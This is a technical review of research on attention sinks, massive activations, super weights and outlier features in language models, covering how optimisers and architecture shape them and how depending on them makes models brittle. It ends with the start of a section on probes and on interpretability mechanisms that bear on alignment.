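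A massive activation would therefore keep the sink's gradient under control. That doesn't explain why one develops, because training lowers the loss, and the loss has no term that favors small gradients. The geometry of RMSNorm may offer an explanation. RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, so the gradient that returns through it is perpendicular to the vector, and a step perpendicular to a vector always makes it longer. Large gradients would lengthen the vector until it was long enough for RMSNorm to shrink them. This is only a sketch, because training updates weights shared by all tokens, not the vector itself. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they explain why massive activations can be useful once a sink exists, but not how the two develop together.

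### The V-scale test

If massive activations are a response to large gradients, weakening the gradients another way should shrink them and leave the sinks in place. Chen and Yao tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 + C}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The model learns the constant $C$ separately for each head. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged, while short ones, such as a sink's, shrink almost to zero. Their gradients shrink too. If $\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$ is 1% of $C$, only about 1% of the gradient passes through in directions perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, and about 3% along it. V-scale doesn't change queries or keys, so a model can still form a sink.

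At both sizes, models trained with V-scale kept their sinks, which were slightly stronger in several layers than in the ordinary models. The first token's vectors in the residual stream were clearly shorter, as were the feed-forward outputs that create its massive activations. Validation loss was also slightly lower.

These models are very small, and V-scale also changes the forward computation. It shrinks short value vectors further, so the rest of the network has to do less to keep a sink's contribution near zero, and the massive activations may have shrunk for that reason. Scaling only the gradients, without changing the outputs, would separate the two explanations.

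Results from two of the seven-billion-parameter models with altered normalisation also fit the gradient account, but they don't distinguish it from the older account of massive activations. One model computed value vectors from the residual stream without normalisation, and the other used Dynamic Tanh. Activations stayed comparatively small in both. The gradient account predicts this because a massive activation couldn't have weakened the gradient on the value path in the first model, and in the second a large value weakens the gradient only in its own channel. The older account predicts it too, because neither design lets a large value create the nearly constant vector that attention receives in ordinary models.

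The gradient account is compatible with the finding that deleting the massive activation from a trained Llama 3 8B removes its sinks. The deletion shows that the sinks depend on the massive activation when the trained model runs, while Chen and Yao argue that sinks cause the massive activation to develop during training.

### Why Adam concentrates large values in particular channels

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the parameters at each step. If we rotate a network's channels, its gradients rotate too, so SGD keeps the original and the rotated copy equivalent throughout training. Adam, on which AdamW is based, breaks this symmetry by scaling each parameter's step separately.

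On its first step, Adam moves every parameter by the same amount, and the gradient determines only the sign of each move. If the gradient for two channels is (1, 0.1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the channels by 45 degrees, let Adam take its first step and rotate back, the step is proportional to (1.41, 0). The update therefore depends on which directions we choose as channels, even though the network and the data are the same.

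This shows that Adam can treat channels differently, but not that doing so produces outliers. Kaul and colleagues tested whether it does using OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's scaling, and rotates the resulting step back. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, with and without OrthoAdam, and combined each option with either standard softmax or softmax-1, which lets a head's attention weights add up to less than one. They measured outliers by the kurtosis of a token's values across channels, which is about 3 for a normal distribution and much higher if a few channels dominate.

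| Design | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Cases where the first token gets most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 2% |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 removed the sink and cut the kurtosis of the first token, where massive activations occur, but did not reduce the kurtosis of the other tokens. OrthoAdam did roughly the reverse. This is good evidence that massive activations and outlier features have different causes, at least in that model. In a Llama-style model of the same size, however, OrthoAdam alone left the other tokens' kurtosis at 170, and it fell to 7 only when Kaul and colleagues added softmax-1.

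Shorter runs tested more optimisers, all with softmax-1 and a single learned gain shared by all channels. Adam gave a kurtosis of 140, and RMSProp, which has Adam's scaling but not its averaging of past gradients, gave 71. SGD with momentum, which has only the averaging, gave 5, so most of Adam's effect on kurtosis seems to come from the scaling. SGD reached a better perplexity than Adam (25.3 against 26.6), but it trained for eight times as many steps.

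The optimiser distinguishes channels, and so do per-channel gains, which most models use. When Kaul and colleagues trained with OrthoAdam, adding these gains raised kurtosis from 3 to 381, higher than the 230 they measured with Adam and the same gains.

He et al. tried SOAP, which also applies Adam's scaling in rotated coordinates but learns the rotation from the gradients. The table shows their results for ordinary 125-million-parameter models that do have a gain for each channel. They define kurtosis differently, so that its minimum is 1.

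| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| AdamW with larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |

A larger $\epsilon$, the constant in the denominator of AdamW's update, makes the per-parameter scaling less uneven for parameters with small gradients. In a seven-billion-parameter model, raising $\epsilon$ cut peak kurtosis from several hundred to under 10 but made training much slower. Lower learning rates also reduced outliers. Bobby He and colleagues conclude that extreme outlier features come from an interaction between normalisation layers and per-parameter scaling.

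### Muon and larger models

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's averaged gradient as one matrix. Any matrix can be written as $\mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$, where the singular values in $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ measure how strongly it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Muon sets these values to about 1, which makes the step roughly $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top$. The step is then about the same size in each of those directions and does not favour any channel. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon.

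In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis of the activations, which is zero for a normal distribution, was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon alone. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave each normalization layer a single gain instead of one per channel and added a learned matrix after the embedding table. They still trained the embedding table with Adam. Perplexity was 11.4 with Adam and 11.2 with the full recipe. The model trained with the full recipe still had attention sinks but no massive activations.

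*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from the optimiser. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, some activations grew about 100 times as large with AdamW as with Muon. The two results may be compatible, because Xie and colleagues measured the size of activations, while Park and colleagues measured how concentrated they are in a few channels. Muon may keep activations small without spreading them more evenly across channels.

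Muon limits each update but not the weights, which can still drift. Xie and colleagues' optimiser also holds each matrix's largest singular value fixed, and activations then stayed level throughout training. According to *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints*, this constraint matters most in the matrices that write the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks to the residual stream. With AdamW, the largest singular value of these matrices grows rapidly early in training. In feed-forward blocks, the matrix is $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$, whose unusually large entries help produce massive activations.

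### Optimiser artefact or useful work

In *S²D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) treat outliers as an artefact of the AdamW optimiser. Park and colleagues likewise conclude that outliers result from training choices and are not inherent to language models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue instead that outliers are useful because they rescale the other channels. They note an earlier, similar finding in StyleGAN, an image generator, where outliers also scale signals during normalisation.

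Both the optimiser and the architecture affect how large outliers become. In experiments that changed only the optimiser, the SOAP model had far weaker outliers than the AdamW model and a better perplexity, so a good model doesn't need one enormous channel. Other experiments kept Adam and changed the architecture. GatedNorm, for example, reduced outliers without raising the loss, so Adam doesn't produce large outliers in every architecture.

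Both views can be right if they explain different things. Suppose all tokens' vectors point in the direction of one unit vector $\mathbf{u}$. He and colleagues' kurtosis is then

$$K = d\sum_{j=1}^{d} u_j^4$$

$K$ is highest if $\mathbf{u}$ lies along a single channel and lowest if it is spread evenly over all channels. RMSNorm divides by the same number in both cases, so a large component shared by all tokens can rescale the rest of the vector without creating an outlier channel, provided the next weight matrix ignores that direction. The need for rescaling could explain the component's size, and the optimiser could explain why it ends up in one channel.

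Measurements by He and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the layer with the worst outliers was also the one where different tokens' vectors were most alike, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8. The strength of this relationship depends on whether the optimiser scales each parameter's update separately.

The results from Kaul and colleagues suggest that OrthoAdam and softmax-1 mostly spread the large values out. In a 350-million-parameter GPT-2, the largest activation on tokens after the first averaged 3,801 with the standard design and 333 with both changes. Kurtosis fell from 162 to 3.1, close to the value of 3 for a normal distribution. If a vector has 1,024 roughly normally distributed values and the largest is 333, its length is about 2,000 to 3,000, which isn't far below 3,801. This rough estimate doesn't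 show that the remaining length does any rescaling.

A direct test would be to look for a large shared direction in a model trained with a rotated optimiser and limit that direction during training, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues did with single channels. If performance suffers, the rescaling was useful and only its location was an artefact. I think this is the more likely outcome, because Park and colleagues also found that their models needed some control over scale. Training became unstable with the gain fixed at 1 and was slow with a much smaller fixed gain, but a single learned gain solved both problems.

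### What the training settings change

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the training settings of their seven-billion-parameter model one at a time. The setting $\beta_2$ controls how slowly AdamW updates its running average of squared gradients.

| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
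| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate never lowered | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The baseline uses a learning rate of 0.0003, a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 and 100 billion tokens. In general, runs with better perplexity had higher sink ratios. Doubling the training data gave the best perplexity and the highest sink ratio. The clearest exception is the run with a constant learning rate, which had a higher sink ratio than the baseline but a worse perplexity.

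Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest using the sink ratio as an indicator of healthy optimisation, but it is only useful for comparing models of the same design. When they replaced the gated feed-forward blocks with an older, ungated kind, the ratio rose to 69% while perplexity stayed at 10.1. With single linear layers, the ratio was 59%, although perplexity was much worse at 12.5. A higher ratio in better-trained models also does not show that sinks improve a model, since gated attention almost eliminates them at the same perplexity. More likely, a model without gated attention needs sinks as no-ops, and better training develops them more fully.

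The size of massive activations does not follow this pattern. Removing weight decay produced by far the largest activation but worsened both perplexity and the sink ratio. Doubling the data halved the largest activation but raised the sink ratio. Extreme size therefore seems to be partly a side effect of unconstrained weights.

The halving is also evidence against the idea that outliers always grow with more AdamW training. Chavan and colleagues base that idea on three vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, each trained more extensively than the last. In the feed-forward block of layer 5, the largest singular value rose from 3.1 to 4.9 to 10.8, and the share of the largest activation that came from the top three singular directions rose from 14% to 89% to 95%. These results link outliers to a few dominant directions in the weights, but the models differ in more than training length. Sun,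 Canziani and colleagues changed only the amount of data, but they measured the single largest activation in a language model, and each result comes from one run.

### Training builds on parts that already exist

Gradient descent improves a network through small changes to its current parameters, not by comparing finished designs. If part of the network already supplies a little of a missing function, training can strengthen that part, which then reduces the pressure to build the function another way. No one has proved that all these structures arise like this, but the account explains why the same function appears in such different places.

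Qiu, Huang and colleagues recorded the largest activations throughout the training of their 24-billion-parameter models. In the model with PreAffine, which gives each channel a learned factor before RMSNorm, outliers surged during the first tenth of training and then quickly faded. This is probably because the learned factors were too small at first to do the rescaling, so the model relied on large activations until the factors had grown. The model with GatedNorm could rescale its channels directly from the start and never had a surge.

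Similarly, sinks and massive activations serve much the same function across models, but the architecture determines their form. A sink forms on the first token under a causal mask, on the fifth when the mask is relaxed, and on an extra learned key if the model has one. Massive activations usually come from a single feed-forward block, but in models without such blocks, smaller ones accumulated over many layers.

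The rest of the network then learns with the structure in place. In BERT, outliers appeared early, around when perplexity began to improve. Puccetti and colleagues followed a model of this type much further into training. They fine-tuned it at different stages to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At first, removing the two outlier channels lowered accuracy more the longer the model had trained. After about a million steps the trend became unsteady, and accuracy without those channels slowly recovered. One channel mattered from early on, while the other became important only later.

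Once a model's other weights have adapted to these structures, changing what caused them may not remove them. Training with Muon from the start can help prevent outliers, but when Chavan and colleagues used it to fine-tune a SigLIP2 model trained with AdamW, large outliers remained. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports more generally that the two optimisers favour different kinds of solution, and that switching between them causes problems in fine-tuning. Chavan and colleagues had more success when they penalised only the largest singular values during fine-tuning, which greatly reduced the outliers and improved 4-bit accuracy by up to 7%.

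## How dependence on them makes models brittle

Once a model's other weights have adapted to one of these structures, a change that looks harmless can disrupt the structure and make the model fail. Researchers have made language models fail by zeroing one parameter, clearing old tokens from memory, leaving out the BOS token, or having the model repeat one word hundreds of times. Each of these disturbs the first token's massive activation or the attention sink that depends on it.

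### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the almost seven billion parameters in the first version of Llama 7B to zero. They call this parameter, which is in the feed-forward block of layer 3, a super weight. Zeroing it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered average accuracy only to 69.2%.

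A super weight matters because it multiplies a very large hidden value. In $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$, the last matrix of a feed-forward block, the weight $w_{kj}$ multiplies the value $a_j$ of hidden unit $j$ and adds the result to channel $k$. A weight of 0.8 that multiplies a hidden value of 500 adds 400 to its channel, while a weight of 1.2 that multiplies a hidden value of 0.1 adds only 0.12. A super weight is also large itself, and its product with $a_j$ is a massive activation.

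Yu and colleagues therefore look for a layer where both the input and the output of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$ contain an extreme value. The position of the extreme value in the input gives $j$, and its position in the output gives $k$. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the extreme values have mostly gone. Most models had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, six. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight connects hidden unit 7890 to channel 2533, the same unit and channel that later studies of massive activations identified.

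Removing Llama 7B's super weight shrank its massive activation by 75% and made the model assign too much probability to common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. With the super weight removed, the most likely prediction was "the", at 9%.

Yu and colleagues also left the super weight at zero and restored only the massive activation. Average accuracy rose to 50.1%, recovering about two fifths of the loss, so they conclude that the super weight also affects the model in some other way. The 50.1% figure is doubtful. The restored model's scores on two of the seven tests equal the original's to two decimal places even though its perplexity was still 721, which suggests a mistake in the table.

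The model seems to need the super weight's function more than that particular weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from the one-billion-parameter OLMo and training a small patch for one row of the matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance through a different mechanism that involved many weights.

### Why size is a poor guide

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the zeroing experiment on ten models. They zeroed the weights at the coordinates from Yu and colleagues in five models and the two largest weights in each of the other five.

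| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 super weight | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 super weights | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
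| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

ARC-Easy consists of four-choice science questions, so guessing scores about 25%. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy because a badly damaged model can still rank four given answers, even when it can no longer write.

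The abstract wrongly cites the lower half of the table as evidence that some models have no super weights. The method of choosing weights changed along with the models. Llama 7B has a super weight, yet zeroing thousands of its other large weights did little harm, so zeroing two large weights in Llama 3.2 1B would probably do nothing whether or not that model has one. It does have a good candidate, since a single hidden unit, number 1417, produces nearly all of its massive activation. An appendix to the paper correctly concludes only that ranking weights by size doesn't reliably find super weights.

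Llama 3.2 3B also shows how much a ranking by size can miss. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each parameter $\theta_i$ by multiplying it by its gradient:

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}$$

If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changed linearly as $\theta_i$ went to zero, this score would equal the rise in loss. Masking about 1,500 parameters with extreme scores, or one in two million, brought Llama 3.2 3B close to zero on most of the coding, mathematics and common-sense tests. Masking the same number of parameters chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did far less damage. This experiment doesn't settle whether Llama 3.2 3B has a super weight, because most of the critical parameters were in the last layers and super weights are usually in early ones.

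Gemma 2 models may really be less vulnerable to the loss of a few weights than Llama and Mistral models. *House of Cards* (2024) used activations instead of weight size to find critical weights. Setting a few of these to zero ruined Llama and Mistral models, but zeroing many barely affected Gemma 2 models. Massive activations build up over many layers in Gemma 2, so perhaps no single weight is responsible for them.

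Mixture-of-experts models replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. Su and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing just three of them is catastrophic and makes the attention sink disappear completely. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, reports a small company experiment in which zeroing just one weight in each of these three experts made the output incoherent.

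### Training only the important weights

Subramanian and colleagues tried training only the few weights that matter so much, which might seem an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task. They used ARC-Easy and compared the method with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix and so changes all its entries together.

| What they trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
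|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| Top 100 weights | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| Top 4,096 weights | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Top 4,096 weights and their neighbours | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix | 64.2% | – |
| LoRA on the same type of matrix | 68.8% | – |

Training only the weights thought to be important reduced both models to chance-level accuracy, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved them. Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, then a large gradient, then a large update. The last step doesn't fit their optimiser, AdamW, which divides each gradient by its own typical size. A simpler explanation is that updates of equal size do more harm when the weight multiplies a large hidden value, because they shift an activation that every later layer depends on staying constant.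 The trained weights changed by 8% on average and by up to 31%, and the rest of the network was frozen, so it couldn't adjust.

The experiment is weaker evidence about super weights than the paper's title implies. Yu and colleagues list two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so nearly all the weights trained in the experiment must not have been super weights. The paper is also inconsistent about how they were selected, describing selection by size in one place and by activation spikes in another. The comparison with random weights comes from a single run on the smaller model. The results do show that a weight can be critical to a model and still be a bad place to make changes.

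### When the first tokens leave memory

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. This store becomes very large for long texts, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the latest few thousand tokens. Output gets worse once the first tokens drop out, as with Llama 2 13B, but Xiao and colleagues found that how much worse varies greatly between models. The table shows perplexity on books when the store permanently kept none, one or four of the first tokens and filled the rest with recent ones.

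| Model | None | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT 7B | 460 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

The softmax explains the collapse. If a head gives the sink a share $\alpha$ of its attention and the sink disappears, every other weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.96, the factor is 25. A head that was adding 4% of an irrelevant average to the residual stream now adds all of it, and most heads do this at once.

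None of the remaining tokens can take over as the sink, because the model computed their keys when other tokens came before them. Recomputing the whole window for every new token avoids the failure, presumably because the oldest remaining token then has nothing before it and becomes a sink. But this is slow. StreamingLLM, which Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps the first four tokens permanently and numbers tokens by their place in the cache. It is up to 22 times as fast as recomputing, and perplexity stayed stable over four million tokens.

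"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested chat models on a continuous stream of ARC-Easy questions. Llama 2 70B Chat answered 91.3% correctly when it saw each question separately. When only recent tokens were kept in memory, it answered 0.1% of the stream correctly. Keeping the first four tokens as well raised this to 91.4%. This doesn't extend the model's memory, because the text between the first four tokens and the recent ones is still discarded.

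### A missing BOS token

Some models are trained with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every sequence. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models this way, 91% of attention heads had a sink. Leaving the token out at test time reduced that to 0.05% and raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900.

A model trained with a BOS token doesn't always develop this dependence. In another version, the BOS token marked the start of each document, and tokens could attend only within their own document. The training sequences had a fixed length, so many began partway through a document, without a BOS token. When the token was left out at test time, this model still had sinks in 50% of its heads, and its loss rose from 2.67 to 2.68.

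Xiao and colleagues saw the same contrast in models with 160 million parameters. With only recent tokens in memory, an ordinary model had a perplexity of 27.9, while a model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sequence had a perplexity of 1,235. When the sink token was also kept, the second model's perplexity fell to 18.0, as good as the ordinary model's with two or more of its first tokens kept. The dedicated token thus reduced the number of initial tokens that had to be kept, but made the model much more dependent on a single token.

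Large models often form sinks in response to more than one cue. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the BOS token to the sixteenth position in several models, and a sink still formed on it. A sink also formed on the first token when that was an ordinary word. These models are less vulnerable to a missing BOS token, since a token can become a sink just by being first.

Developers could avoid the problem with little downside. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that some open models are trained with a BOS token and others without one, and that the choice makes little difference to performance. In the longer of its two pairs of training runs, the model trained with the token scored 59.1% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 59.0% for the model trained without it.

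### Repeated words that look like a first token

Llama 7B can fail at repeating a word. In one example, after a long run of "poem", it began writing about the Industrial Revolution in the United States. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced this behaviour to the circuit that recognises the first token (*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, 2025).

Llama 2 has no direct signal for absolute position. In its first attention layer, a token's query barely matches its own key, so the token attends to earlier tokens instead. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it attends to itself. Its vector then differs enough from those of later tokens that the value of one hidden unit separates the two groups perfectly. In the next layer, two hidden units respond to this difference and write the massive activation.

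This circuit really detects a token that receives nothing from different tokens, and a long run of one word produces the same condition. Suppose $k$ ordinary tokens come first, each with a logit of $a$, followed by $n$ copies of one word with a logit of 0. At the last copy, the ordinary tokens' share of the attention is

$$\frac{k e^{a}}{k e^{a} + n}$$

If five ordinary tokens each have a logit 5 higher than the copies of a repeated word, together they receive 99% of the last copy's attention after 10 copies, 43% after 1,000 and 7% after 10,000. Llama's position signals change queries and keys but not values, so in the first layer all the copies have the same value vector, and averaging them leaves it unchanged. The last copy's output therefore approaches that of the word on its own, as if it were the first token. Yona and colleagues prove that this convergence holds through the whole network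 as the number of copies, $n$, grows without limit.

The model then gives the repeated words massive activations, and each of these words draws attention as if it were the sink. The hidden units responsible are the ones the super weights read, although the two teams started from different problems. The table counts layers from one.

| Model | Layer | Units found through repeated words | Unit read by the super weight | Repeats needed |
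|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3 | 7003 | 7003 | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 7890, 10411 | 7890 | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 7310, 8572 | 7310 | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 198, 2427 | – | 4,000 |

A small repair to Llama 2 supports this account. Yona and colleagues recorded unit 7890's value on the second token, where it is normally low, and held the unit at that value on every later token. The repeated words no longer became sinks, and scores on five benchmarks changed by less than one point each. The same kind of repair lowered all five of Mistral 7B's scores, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The account is incomplete, though, because repeating "dust" or "bit" doesn't create sinks in Llama 2, and the researchers didn't work out how the other models' first layers detect the first token.

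### Why there is no backup

In all four failures, much of the model depends on one place. A single massive activation supplies sinks to heads in dozens of layers, and it can depend on one weight, one expert or one token. Engineers often avoid this kind of arrangement by adding a spare, but training has no reason to add one. Suppose the structure is missing from a fraction $p$ of training sequences. Training then lowers

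$$(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{present}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{missing}}$$

When $p$ is zero, the second term vanishes, and the loss without the structure can be arbitrarily high. The BOS experiments test this directly. Removing the token made performance collapse when every training sequence had begun with it, but performance hardly changed when some had not.

The same reasoning applies to weights, because training never switches one off unless it uses dropout, which disables random parts of the network. *House of Cards* suggests that dropout may have kept another model, phi-3-medium, from depending too heavily on a few weights, but no one has tested this by training the model with and without dropout.

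Crude cues also trigger these structures. The cues only had to work on the training data, where a token that receives no information from different tokens is nearly always the first. Even a new chat format can change where a structure appears. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found that the super experts in a Qwen model give their largest output on the first token of plain text. In the model's chat format, their largest output was on the second token, which names the speaker's role, in all 232 inputs checked, regardless of what the messages contained.

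People who triggered these failures usually had no reason to expect them. Dropping the oldest tokens from memory looks safe to someone who thinks of attention as looking up relevant words. Removing experts based on how often the model uses them also looks safe, but *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* found that several sets of experts chosen this way included super experts.

Engineers have also protected these structures without knowing it. AWQ, a method for storing weights in fewer bits, automatically searches for channels to scale up before rounding. Yu and colleagues found that it had multiplied Llama 7B's super weight by 12. SqueezeLLM, another such method, keeps the most extreme 0.05% of values in high precision, and these always included the super weights.

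### Do the structures also make models more stable?

Relying on an attention sink can make a model robust to a changed word in its prompt but fragile when the sink is removed. Barbero and colleagues found that changing a word disturbed the rest of a Gemma 7B prompt much less when the BOS token was present. Changing a word in the middle of a prompt leaves the sink intact, and the sink limits how far the change spreads. Removing the BOS token disables the sink, which affects every head that relied on it.

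Stability doesn't require a sink, which weakens the objection. Gated attention nearly eliminates sinks and tolerates higher learning rates than ordinary attention. Weakening a sink isn't always harmful, either. Zhu and colleagues weakened the sinks of trained models by letting the first token receive information from the whole prompt, and accuracy improved. Most of the freed attention went to the image in two Gemma 3 models, and to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL. These models may have avoided the failures seen in models that lost the first token because the token was still there to absorb excess attention.

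### Which failures newer designs avoid

Memory eviction is largely a solved problem. Xiao and colleagues report that several widely used systems for running language models, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, have adopted StreamingLLM. A learned sink term like the one in GPT-OSS is a more complete fix, because it is a model parameter and is never evicted.

A fixed term in the softmax denominator, as in softmax-1, is less reliable. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with one. When they kept only recent tokens in memory, its perplexity was 29,214, compared with 27.9 for the ordinary model. Keeping the first token as well lowered it to 19.9, so the model had evidently still been using that token as a sink. Others have found that softmax-1 nearly eliminates sinks. Given these conflicting results, each design has to pass the eviction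 test before anyone can assume it is safe.

A learned sink term or a gate should also protect against a missing BOS token, if the heads use it. Training on varied sequences gives the same protection without changing the architecture.

Super weights may be rarer in mixture-of-experts models. When Wesel zeroed candidate super weights in several of these models, only Qwen3's output became incoherent. Wesel suspects that the other models' training, which pushes them to spread tokens evenly across experts, prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable. The test was small and may have missed critical weights. Models with gated attention form few massive activations, so they should have no super weights of this kind, but that is still a prediction. They keep their outlier features, so they may still be prone to low-precision errors.

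Repeated words are the hardest case. A model without massive activations can't place them on the wrong tokens, so the false sinks should disappear. But softmax attention still dilutes the earlier text as the repetitions accumulate, and a gate that multiplies attention's output can't recover information lost in the averaging. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their repair doesn't remove this weakness.

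## Undesigned mechanisms that bear on alignment

Attention sinks and massive activations affect how reliably a model works, but not which requests it refuses or what it reports about itself. Researchers have recently described mechanisms that bear more directly on alignment: neurons whose activity predicts whether the model's answer will be correct, a circuit that lets some models report that someone has altered their activations, and attention heads that weaken refusals of harmful requests.

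Evidence shows that nobody trained models to form attention sinks, that the sinks occur in a few places, that attention heads use them, and that the rest of the model depends on them. Researchers have tested the newer mechanisms much less.

### What a probe leaves open

Most of this research starts with a probe trained on a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the quantity it predicts, but not whether that quantity is concentrated in a few parts, whether the model uses it, or whether anything else depends on it.

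Concentration is the least obvious of these, because a probe that reads only a few channels can work well even when the quantity is everywhere. Suppose a model has 3,584 channels, and each contains the same quantity plus independent noise of equal variance. The average of $k$ channels then has a correlation with the quantity of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{k+1}}$$

The probe scores 0.9999 on all 3,584 channels and 0.986 on any 36 of them. Discarding 99% of the channels barely lowers its score, even though no channel is more informative than the others. To show that the information is concentrated in certain channels, a probe on those channels has to beat one on a random selection of the same size, and a probe on the remaining channels has to do badly.

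Later layers may also ignore what a probe can read, as seems to happen with the image content in DINOv2's registers. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, by Fujisawa and Kondo, gives a similar example from a language model. They compared Qwen3-4B with a copy fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning, using a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features to describe the activations of both models. Features specific to one model reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from different random starting points, but removing those features did not affect the task detectably more than removing random ones of matched size. They used only 100 paired tests, so they could have missed a small effect.

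A removal test comes closer than a probe to showing that a model depends on a quantity, but zeroing a channel also deletes everything else in it. If the chosen channels happen to be the large ones, zeroing them can badly damage the model for reasons unrelated to that quantity, so it matters that Fujisawa and Kondo's control matched the channels for size.

### Neurons that predict success

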